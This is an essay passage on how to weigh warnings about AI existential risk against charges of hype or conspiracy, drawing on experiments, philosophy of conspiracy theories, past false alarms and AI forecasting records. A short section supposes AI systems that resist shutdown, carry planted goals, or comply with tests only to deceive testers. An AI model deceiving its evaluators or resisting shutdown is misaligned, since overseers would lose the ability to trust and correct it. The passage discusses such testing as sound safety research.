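The theory about distraction is the easiest to test, because it is about how people react. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

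Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

As expected, headlines about existential danger raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted readers from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, those ratings rose by 0.18 points. In the second, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. This is the study's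 best evidence for distraction, but the drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about existential danger.

A few alarming headlines don't seem to make readers care less about bias or job losses. But someone can stay concerned about a problem and still have no time to deal with it. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas editors have to choose what goes on the front page and legislators have to choose which bills to debate. An experiment that measured how people divided a fixed budget or an hour of reading would test the critics' fear more directly. The result also doesn't show what companies intend, since they might try to distract people and fail.

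Swoboda and colleagues examine the choices of companies and governments more directly. They break the argument into the four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk: such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

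The causal claims are the weakest. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation and could also explain the growing fear. Technology executives already had the money and power to dominate policy debates. As for steering the discussion, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about danger would have little reason to do that, although it might want to control who talked about it.

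In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This is one state in one year, but it is the opposite of what the critics feared. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data might help with present harms but do nothing about an AI system that escapes control, so a government would have to decide how much to spend on each. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. By the reasoning above, readers should give less weight to the paper's unsupported judgements and check its examples as usual.

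### Motives for saying that AI is safe

People can profit from reassurance as well as from alarm. Suppose someone with money in AI has a 90 percent chance of calling it safe if it is safe, and an 80 percent chance if it is dangerous. Hearing that person call AI safe should lower a listener's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 10 percent to about 9 percent. Suppose an expert with nothing at stake has an 80 percent chance of calling AI safe if it is safe, and a 20 percent chance if it is dangerous. The same reassurance from that expert should lower the listener's estimate from 10 percent to under 3 percent.

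Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, looked for such interests among the people who attacked AI safety advocates after Coxon's resignation. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine predated the resignation and grew sharply after it. Much of the activity came from accounts linked to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and several anti-regulation political groups that the firm funds.

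Johnston concludes that those who accuse others of a concerted campaign are running one too. His evidence only partly supports this. He counted accounts that promoted the backlash but not those that promoted alarm, though he acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote alarm. Several prolific critics had no known ties to the industry, including Stewartson, who dismisses the fears from the left. Shared interests can produce similar posts without coordination, as defenders of the safety groups would say of their own side. Conflicts of interest have also affected reassurances outside AI, such as a 2020 letter in *The Lancet* rejecting suggestions that COVID had an unnatural origin.

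### When a bad origin undermines a theory

Rejecting a claim merely because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A tenant might report a smell of gas only to get out of a lease, and there might still be a leak. The tenant's motive justifies giving the report less weight, but not ignoring a gas detector that goes off.

In *Genealogical undermining for conspiracy theories*, Alexios Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2023) argues that a theory's origins can still be a legitimate reason to doubt it. In his account, a theory loses its support if the process that produced it operates without regard for truth. He focuses on conspiracy theories that are themselves the product of a conspiracy. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, for instance, purports to record Jewish leaders planning world domination, but antisemites fabricated it. Someone who knows this can reject the document as evidence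 of the plot without investigating each claim in it.

Stamatiadis-Bréhier's modern examples are the industries that deny the safety of vaccines and human responsibility for climate change. Anti-vaccine organizations sell supplements, books and films, and one estimate he cites puts the annual revenue of 22 of them at $36 million. They adapt the same message to different audiences, telling prospective mothers about infertility and Black parents about autism, and they set up groups that look like independent movements. Oil companies have also funded apparently independent groups that dispute climate science, and ExxonMobil's internal documents suggest that the company knew about human-caused warming while it did so. If an anti-vaccine organization then produces a theory about a new vaccine, people have grounds for suspicion before they study the details. He calls this "local generalism" because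 the suspicion applies to a whole class of theories, but only those from a particular bad source.

One objection he considers is that a bad origin justifies only giving a theory lower priority for investigation. He replies that it justifies more than that if one can describe the mechanism that produced the theory, because a mechanism that operates regardless of whether the theory is true gives no reason to expect it to be true. Another objection is that the evidence against the source might itself be a smear. Vaccine opponents, for example, could say that drug companies invented the story of an anti-vaccine industry. He grants that this is possible but says they would need better evidence for it than there is against the source.

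Dentith raises the objection most relevant to warnings, imagining climate scientists who secretly agree to exaggerate their evidence because governments have done too little. Because these scientists are a reliable source, nobody could tell from their record that this warning was false. Stamatiadis-Bréhier answers that scientists could not do this often and remain reliable, and that more extreme falsehoods would be harder to get past the checks that made them reliable. This answer is more reassuring about science in general than about a single urgent warning, which colleagues may not have had time to check.

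He also accepts that bad sources sometimes produce true theories. Yet at points he suggests that a bad origin gives good reason to think a theory *false*, which requires more than a source's indifference to truth. If a source would say the same thing whether or not it was true, exposing the source only returns listeners to how likely they thought the theory was before they heard it. The distinction between losing a reason to believe a theory and gaining a reason to reject it hardly matters for the *Protocols*, because a secret plan for world domination is so improbable to begin with, but it matters a good deal for AI, where informed people start from very different views of the probabilities.

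A critic could undermine the general worry about AI in this way only by showing that companies' publicity produced it. Amodei's debate with Yudkowsky in 2013 and the views of academics make that hard to believe. The argument is more promising against a particular announcement, such as a company's statement that its unreleased model is too dangerous for the public, when the company has all the evidence and stands to gain from the attention. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a research group's summary of its study of industry influence, recommends remedies from campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies, including binding rules for dealings between government and industry. Letting outside evaluators test the unreleased model and publish their findings would be a more direct remedy for such an announcement. If they confirmed the danger, the company's motive would no longer be a reason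 to doubt it.

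## Judging a warning by the kind of claim it is

Someone who knows nothing about a speaker's motives may still distrust a warning because it sounds like earlier ones that proved false, such as predictions that the world would end. They give the warning a low prior because the base rate for similar claims is low. The caretaker with a log of 200 gas reports reasoned soundly in the same way, but knew what counted as a gas report and how many had been right. With a warning about AI, people can dispute which earlier claims count as similar and how many of those were right.

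### Generalism and particularism

Philosophers have debated this kind of dismissal most in connection with conspiracy theories. Generalists think people may distrust conspiracy theories as a class, while particularists think they must judge each one on its own evidence. Most philosophers who write on the subject have been particularists, partly for a practical reason. David Coady, for instance, warned that people who are too unwilling to believe in conspiracies make conspirators harder to detect.

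In *Some problems with particularism*, Harris (2022) defends a form of generalism. He defines a conspiracy theory as one that alleges a conspiracy and conflicts with the consensus of the relevant "epistemic authorities", the people with credentials and positions in the subject. By this definition, the theory that explosives brought down the towers on September 11 is a conspiracy theory, but the accepted account of the attacks is not, even though it involves a plot. Harris says a theory's status can change, and that the claim that the US National Security Agency spied on Americans on a large scale may once have been a conspiracy theory but isn't now. An allegation is also not a conspiracy theory if experts are divided over it and some of them substantially support it.

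Harris agrees with particularists that the right verdict on a conspiracy theory depends on the evidence. He rejects the stronger view that there is no evidence against such theories as a class, because he thinks their track record counts against them. When the cargo ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, some people linked it to Hillary Clinton. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory have variously proposed that Joe Biden was replaced by a hologram, a clone or the actor James Woods. The Biden theories contradict one another, so most of them must be false. Harris thinks only a very small share of conspiracy theories are true, though he doesn't estimate a figure.

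Suppose 1 in 50 theories of this kind is true, and a journalist investigating one of them finds a type of document that exists for 80 percent of the true theories and 4 percent of the false ones. Of 1,000 such theories, 20 are true and 980 are false, so the document exists for 16 true theories and about 39 false ones. The probability that the journalist's theory is true is therefore 16 in 55, or about 29 percent. A second, independent document of the same strength would raise it to 89 percent. Someone who starts with a low prior can therefore still come to believe the theory, provided somebody looks for the documents.

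Harris also argues that fitting the evidence is a poor test of a conspiracy theory, because believers can make almost any theory fit. If an engineer disputes the theory about explosives, for example, believers can say that the engineer is part of the cover-up. A false theory may then fit the evidence as well as a true one would, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 and leaves the probability at 2 percent. The journalist's document is stronger evidence because finding it would be surprising if the theory were false.

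One objection is that authorities can be unreliable, as they were in the Soviet Union. Harris replies with the example of nutrition scientists, who often contradict one another. People may hesitate to believe what these scientists recommend but still have good reason to doubt a claim the scientists reject, since nobody else is more likely to be right. This reply is weaker where experts are afraid to speak, because some who seem to agree may only be keeping quiet.

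In *Some Conspiracy Theories*, Dentith (2023) responds to other work by Harris and several like-minded philosophers, arguing that their criticisms apply only to some conspiracy theories, even if "some" means many, and so can serve only as guidelines for judging particular cases. This is also a good reply to the argument from the track record, because the class is so mixed. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 theories resemble the hologram theory and all 900 are false. The other 100 allege that a government agency hid a program from the public, and 20 of those are true. The base rate for the whole class is still 1 in 50, but for theories about hidden programs it is 1 in 5, and the journalist's document would raise the probability of such a theory to 83 percent.

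Harris partly anticipates this, saying that people can tell preposterous theories from the rest only by examining them more closely, after they have assigned a prior. But people can tell a theory about holograms from one about a hidden program in a few seconds, so there is rarely any reason to base the prior on the broader class.

Boudry and Napolitano regard the dispute as largely verbal. They argue that particularism is obviously right if "conspiracy theory" is used in its minimal sense, since some plots are real, while generalism is obviously right if the term is pejorative, since the belief is then unfounded by definition. Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, reply that philosophers have to argue for a definition rather than simply pick one. Someone investigating what, if anything, is wrong with believing conspiracy theories shouldn't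 start from a definition that assumes something is.

They also point out that some particularists, including Coady, define conspiracy theories by their conflict with an official account. Harris defines them similarly, but these particularists deny that such conflict justifies dismissing a theory. So at least part of the disagreement is real, and it is about how much official rejection should count against a theory. In practice the two sides differ little. Harris recommends initial doubt that evidence can overcome, and Dentith would let suspicious features guide an investigation. Neither position supports using the label to avoid looking at the evidence.

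### Whether AGI resembles a conspiracy theory

In October 2025, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven wrote in MIT Technology Review that belief in AGI had a lot in common with a conspiracy theory. In the essay, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), he added that AGI was "not exactly" a conspiracy and that he did not mean to dismiss the often jaw-dropping results of people in the field. The Genetic Literacy Project (2025) reprinted part of the essay the next month without that qualification. Its headline called the fear of machines smarter than people "just another conspiracy theory". That is almost the same wording that accompanied a large drop in support in the Kennedy experiment.

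The forecast that AGI will arrive is not a conspiracy theory on Harris's definition, because it alleges no plot and the many worried researchers in Grace's survey show that experts have not reached a consensus against it. How often conspiracy theories turn out to be false therefore doesn't automatically tell us how likely the forecast is to be false. Heaven's comparison has to rest on features that the two share, and a shared feature is a reason for doubt only if false claims have it more often than true ones.

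Heaven says that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to keep people believing when events go against it. He observes that nobody agrees on what AGI is, and that when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they moved their forecasts later instead of doubting that AGI would come. The vagueness is a fault, because forecasters who haven't said what AGI is can't be wrong about when it arrives. But people who had expected more from GPT-5 were right to move their forecasts later. The test of their reasoning is whether they also became less confident that AGI would come at all, and whether they had said beforehand what would change their minds.

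One of Heaven's interviewees, the researcher Jeremy Cohen, had studied a much clearer case, an Arizona community called People Unlimited whose members believed that they were immortal. When some of them died, including two founders, the others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong, so no death could count against the belief. A forecast of AGI by 2030, however, can be shown to be wrong, so long as the forecaster says what AGI would have to do.

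The next feature Heaven lists is the promise of a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths. He had met researchers who talked as if they knew something he did not, but none could tell him what it was. That is a fair complaint about those researchers, but people who expect AGI have published their arguments at length. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote a 165-page manifesto, and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller. Heaven says the book offers little evidence for its claims, and readers can check whether he is right.

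The last feature on his list is a hope of salvation from the horrors of the world. This describes some company leaders well. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI will begin an era in which people colonize the galaxy. But it is a poor description of the warnings. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Heaven that the field was on track to build systems that would kill everybody and should stop immediately. Hope is also weak evidence against a claim, since people hoped for a polio vaccine and one was developed. Like a financial interest, hope is a reason to give less weight to a person's word.

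Near the end, Heaven turns to another common feature of conspiracy theories, a powerful group that secretly controls events. He concedes that people who expect AGI don't accuse anyone of this, but suggests that the Silicon Valley executives who promote AGI and profit from it may be such a group. This claim about motives has little bearing on what machines will be able to do.

Heaven also compares AGI's move from the fringe to the mainstream with the path of a successful conspiracy theory. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title, said that people who talked about it in the early 2000s were on the "lunatic fringe". But experts have also resisted ideas that proved correct, such as the meteorite theory of the dinosaurs' extinction.

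When Heaven suggested to Krueger that AGI sounded like an article of faith, Krueger said this was completely backwards and that people who were sure it would not happen were the ones relying on faith. A skeptic who responds to every new ability by saying that real intelligence is something else holds a belief as hard to refute as any Heaven describes.

### Warnings that evidence could refute

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the fear of AI killing everyone is unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it.

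Some warnings about AI deserve this criticism. "AI will one day destroy humanity" has no date, so no number of safe years could refute it, whereas "AI will destroy humanity by the end of 2030" would be refuted if humanity survived into 2031. Many warnings give a date but say only that AI *could* destroy humanity by then, which survival would not contradict.

A single outcome also can't easily refute a probability. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade would fit either result. But readers can check a forecaster's record over many predictions. If someone gives each of 50 unrelated events a 10 percent chance and 25 of them happen, that person's next estimate deserves little trust. People who warn of a catastrophe can make their judgment easier to check by also forecasting smaller events that would happen sooner.

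Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim in their title: if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. The only direct test would be to build it, which they want to prevent. Claims about the effects of a full-scale nuclear war have the same problem, so researchers test the parts of the argument separately. AI researchers can do the same, for example by testing whether existing systems keep pursuing a goal from training after circumstances change, whether they resist being switched off in a simulation, and whether auditors can find a goal planted in a system. The results would not settle what a much more powerful system would do, but they should change people's estimates.

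Testing fails if people count every result in their own favor. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 30 percent, and thinks a safe system would accept being switched off in 95 percent of tests and a dangerous one in 80 percent. A dangerous system is then four times as likely to resist as a safe one (20 percent against 5 percent), so resistance raises the estimate to 63 percent. Compliance lowers it to about 27 percent. The drop is small because a dangerous system might comply to deceive its testers, but the estimate still has to fall. Someone who becomes more worried when a system resists, and no less worried when it complies, is counting every result in their own favor, as the members of People Unlimited do.

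### Choosing the class

Suppose a researcher warns that AI will escape human control within ten years and cause a catastrophe. The political scientist Jon Lindsay might treat this as a prophecy, since his *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) discusses the excitement about AGI under the heading "The AGI Coming is Nigh!" The sociologist Kelly Joyce, whom Heaven interviewed, sees AGI predictions as part of the technology industry's long pattern of overpromising. Goertzel told Heaven that AGI skeptics resembled the pundits who had explained why human flight and electrical power would never work. The warning also belongs with scientists' safety warnings, such as Patricia Hunt's about bisphenol A, because the person giving it studies AI.

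The choice of category can matter more than the evidence. This table uses invented base rates, and in each case the listener then receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Class the listener chooses | Supposed base rate | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of doom | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Bold technology forecasts | 1 in 50 | 29% |
| Safety warnings from experts | 1 in 5 | 83% |

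Three listeners who agree about the evidence could therefore respond differently, with one ridiculing the warning, one taking it seriously and one believing it. A listener who can't decide between the classes could give them equal weight, and would then start at about 7 percent and finish at about 61 percent.

No class is the only correct one, but some are easier to defend than others. The past claims in a class should resemble the new one in whatever made them succeed or fail. Prophets who calculated the date of the apocalypse from scripture failed because their method had no connection with the events it was supposed to predict. An AI researcher who extrapolates from measurements of what AI systems can do may still be mistaken, but the prophets' failures are not much of a guide to how often such forecasts are wrong. The comparison is fairer if the researcher is guessing and only the vocabulary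 is technical.

The record of extinction forecasts is also biased, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Every surviving record therefore shows a success rate of zero, however great the dangers were. Forecasts of smaller disasters, such as epidemics or financial crashes, don't have this problem.

Listeners also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they treat the warning as an expert safety warning because the researcher has laboratory results, they have already used those results to choose a base rate of 1 in 5. Multiplying the odds by 20 for the same results would make the warning look much stronger than it is.

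### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation often say that governments have acted on many health and environmental alarms that turned out to be false. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked 88 examples that such critics had given, most of them from four works, and agreed that four were false alarms. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later presented these results in a report for the European Environment Agency.

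The study counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" if it met two conditions. First, regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Second, later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 to 95 percent, that the risk did not exist. The study looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews and then at the scientific literature.

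They classed 28 of the cases as real risks, including acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. They considered the evidence inconclusive in another 32, including the effects of mobile phones. Eleven were alarms that led to no regulation. In seven, critics had considered only part of the risk. Six involved a trade-off between two risks, as with the nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism.

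The four cases they upheld were all American. Regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that doesn't appear to operate in people. Regulators were also slow to allow food irradiation, although reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a plant disease returned as severely as the year before, but it didn't. The fourth case was the 1976 campaign to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

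Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the low count might result from the criteria. According to Cox, the original study called many highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as known causes. The Scientific Alliance, a critic of precautionary regulation, objected in an article on Cambridge Network that the study counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it. Hansen and Tickner therefore list the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as an unregulated alarm because no government restricted the vaccine, even though large studies found no link with autism and vaccination rates fell in Britain.

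A risk can also be real but exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some highly sensitive forests, although most forests were not known to be affected. They also classify Love Canal as a real risk, whereas Kuran and Sunstein use it as an example of an exaggerated scare, and they could both be correct.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. The share of false positives also depends heavily on how the undecided cases are counted. Four of all 88 cases is about 5 percent, but if the count includes only the real risks and the false positives, the share is 4 in 32, or 12.5 percent. If half of the undecided cases eventually proved false and the other half real, it would be 20 in 64, or 31 percent.

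These figures don't give a listener the base rate for a new warning, because the 88 cases are all alarms that critics had called false. They leave out the many alarms that never attracted such criticism or were forgotten. The study is good evidence that critics of regulation often call an alarm false when the risk is real or unsettled. It can't support the broader conclusion in a PreventionWeb summary that a precautionary approach is "nearly always beneficial". To find out how often warnings are right, researchers would need a list of warnings that someone drew up before knowing the outcomes.

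### Swine flu and the Year 2000 problem

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Officials at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) also reasoned from two patterns in past influenza outbreaks, though both rested on very few cases. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and epidemics seemed to come every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so the next was about due.

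A member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but according to the minutes the committee never really discussed this. In March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone, saying one should "gamble on the side of caution". Consumer advocate Ralph Nader's Health Research Group replied that everyone was being too alarmist, and hinted at a plot between officials and scientists to waste taxpayers' money. There was also better evidence against the program, because British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers and only four developed even minor symptoms.

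The CDC suspended the program in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. Doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, and six of them were fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. The feared pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision to vaccinate was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. They argue that a reasonable warning can be wrong, though the storage proposal suggests that the government could have prepared for a pandemic at less risk.

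The warning was clearly a false alarm, because swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Vaccinating a fifth of Americans can't explain its absence in other countries.

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and January 1, 2000 passed without major disruption. Rankin, in *Rankin On Thursday*, described people who concluded that computer consultants had invented the bug in a grand conspiracy. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (2000) called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted*.

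The quiet passing of 1 January 2000 is almost no evidence about whether the Y2K danger was real. Suppose that if the danger was real, repairs had a 90 percent chance of preventing serious trouble, and that if it was imaginary, a quiet day was 99 percent likely. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.91, which would lower a 50 percent estimate that the danger was real to about 48 percent. Computers that nobody had repaired are more informative. In *Y2K*, a blog post, the economist John Quiggin recalls that skeptics had predicted a non-event even for schools, businesses and whole countries that had done little to prepare. They wanted to "fix on failure", which meant repairing most systems only if something went wrong. Italy and the former Soviet bloc spent comparatively little and had few visible problems. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), Quiggin concluded that most of the worldwide spending had been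 unproductive or at least misdirected.

Defenders of the repairs have answers to this. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) said that many date failures had occurred but repair work had kept them isolated. It argued that developing countries had less trouble because they depended less on technology and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said there had been more problems overseas than the press reported because many people were too embarrassed to talk about them, according to the Deseret News. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the event and are less convincing for Italy than for poorer countries.

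Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, gave another argument for the more than $8 billion that federal agencies had spent on Y2K. He said in Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) that private companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would never have let them waste the money. But boards that had heard the same warnings as the government could have made the same mistake.

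The Y2K bug was probably real, and much of the spending was probably still unnecessary. Critics who call Y2K a failed prophecy ignore the repairs, but Italy prepared much less and also had few problems, so it isn't clearly a disaster averted either. The same difficulty arises in compiling a base rate from quiet outcomes whenever people took steps to prevent the danger, because the warning may have been false or the prevention may have worked. For a single computer, though, engineers could test the warning without waiting for the new year or arguing about earlier scares. They could copy the program, set the clock forward to January 2000 and see whether it still worked.

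## How AI forecasts dismissed as hype turned out

People who call an AI forecast hype are predicting that AI will do less than the forecaster says, or do it later, and this can be checked once the date has passed. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued in an article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company executives' hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published nineteen months later, Todd (2026) reviewed the earlier article's figures for the end of 2026 and judged that about three were on track and three or four had been too low.

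One author's review of his own article proves little. Better evidence comes from forecasts that researchers collected from many people before anyone knew the outcome. Most of those people never called anything hype, but those who gave low forecasts doubted that AI would progress quickly, as people who use that label do.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting contest in which 169 people took part between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. They included superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the contest's 172 questions had answers.

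One question for the superforecasters and AI experts was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated how language models would score on three standard tests. On average across all four results, the superforecasters had given the actual outcome a 9.7 percent chance and the experts 24.6 percent.

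The experts considered the gold medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, so the result is some evidence that they understood AI progress better. But at 8.6 percent, the experts still thought it unlikely. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models were improving would have got all four results wrong, so these shouldn't count as four separate mistakes.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. People who dismissed AI forecasts as hype because new technologies usually disappoint would have been right to apply that reasoning to hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups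 did no better than a simple algorithm that continued the current trend.

### When AI would solve a famous problem

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of a December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd reports that the median answer was around 2054. Alexander cited the same survey on the danger of extinction.

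Less than two years later, AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published the solution on September 8, 2026, the day Coxon announced his resignation, and a computer has checked the proof. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

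Other forecasters had expected such a result sooner than the survey's respondents, but hardly anyone expected it in 2026. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median forecast from 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although the question required the AI to work independently and the paper to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years. On the same site, 230 people answered isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and put the chance at 38 percent. Todd himself gave a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

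Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this progress. Todd says that when Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic, called it "pure fantasy". The forecast came true within about fourteen months.

The Navier–Stokes result was one of several AI successes in mathematics. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) said they would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation". *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists older problems that people had settled with AI's help by August, including a question that Paul Erdős and two colleagues asked in 1966.

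Enthusiasts can overstate even this record. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) goes further than the evidence when it concludes that AI can now automatically solve a typical well-defined research problem 90 percent of the time. The best models score roughly 90 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, but that benchmark's problems have known answers. The same survey reports that AI had solved 10 of 49 previously unsolved problems, five of them without human help. Those 49 are probably harder than typical research problems, so the true figure may lie somewhere between these results.

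### Who came closest

Todd compared four groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

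The tournament supports ranking experts above superforecasters on AI, though on only four questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders were warning about. But the forecasts in the table below, which combines some of Todd's figures with others from the AI Futures Project, erred in both directions.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
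|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, at the end of 2025 (respondents to a survey) | 88% | 81% |
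| An AI company worth $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The software test is an exception, because people who followed AI closely expected more progress than there was. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which analyzes their survey answers, reports that they underestimated the revenue of AI companies by about half. They also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24 percent at the end of 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3.

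Todd also had a reason to want this result, since critics had accused him of repeating hype. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them concern benchmarks, which companies try hard to beat. Still, the gaps are large, such as the one between 32 and 94 percent, and most of his numbers are public, so readers can check those without having to trust him.

### AI 2027

The scenario Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published that April is a stricter test, because its critics had more to object to. It describes AI that automates AI research during 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. In one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone. The authors called 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their medians were somewhat later. (A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still expect it to happen after 2027, if the remaining probability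 is spread over many later years.)

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July as more data came in. At that rate, progress the scenario expected in twelve months would take sixteen. Todd's range of 70 to 90 percent is higher overall but includes their July estimate.

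The grade depends on the authors' own choices. They averaged over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 percent in February. One of their original graphs also contained an error. AI's ability to complete long programming tasks was growing at 66 percent of the speed shown on that graph, but it was on schedule compared with the curve their model should have produced. They also found that AI was speeding up software research less than they had predicted, mostly because they had overestimated the speedup in early 2025.

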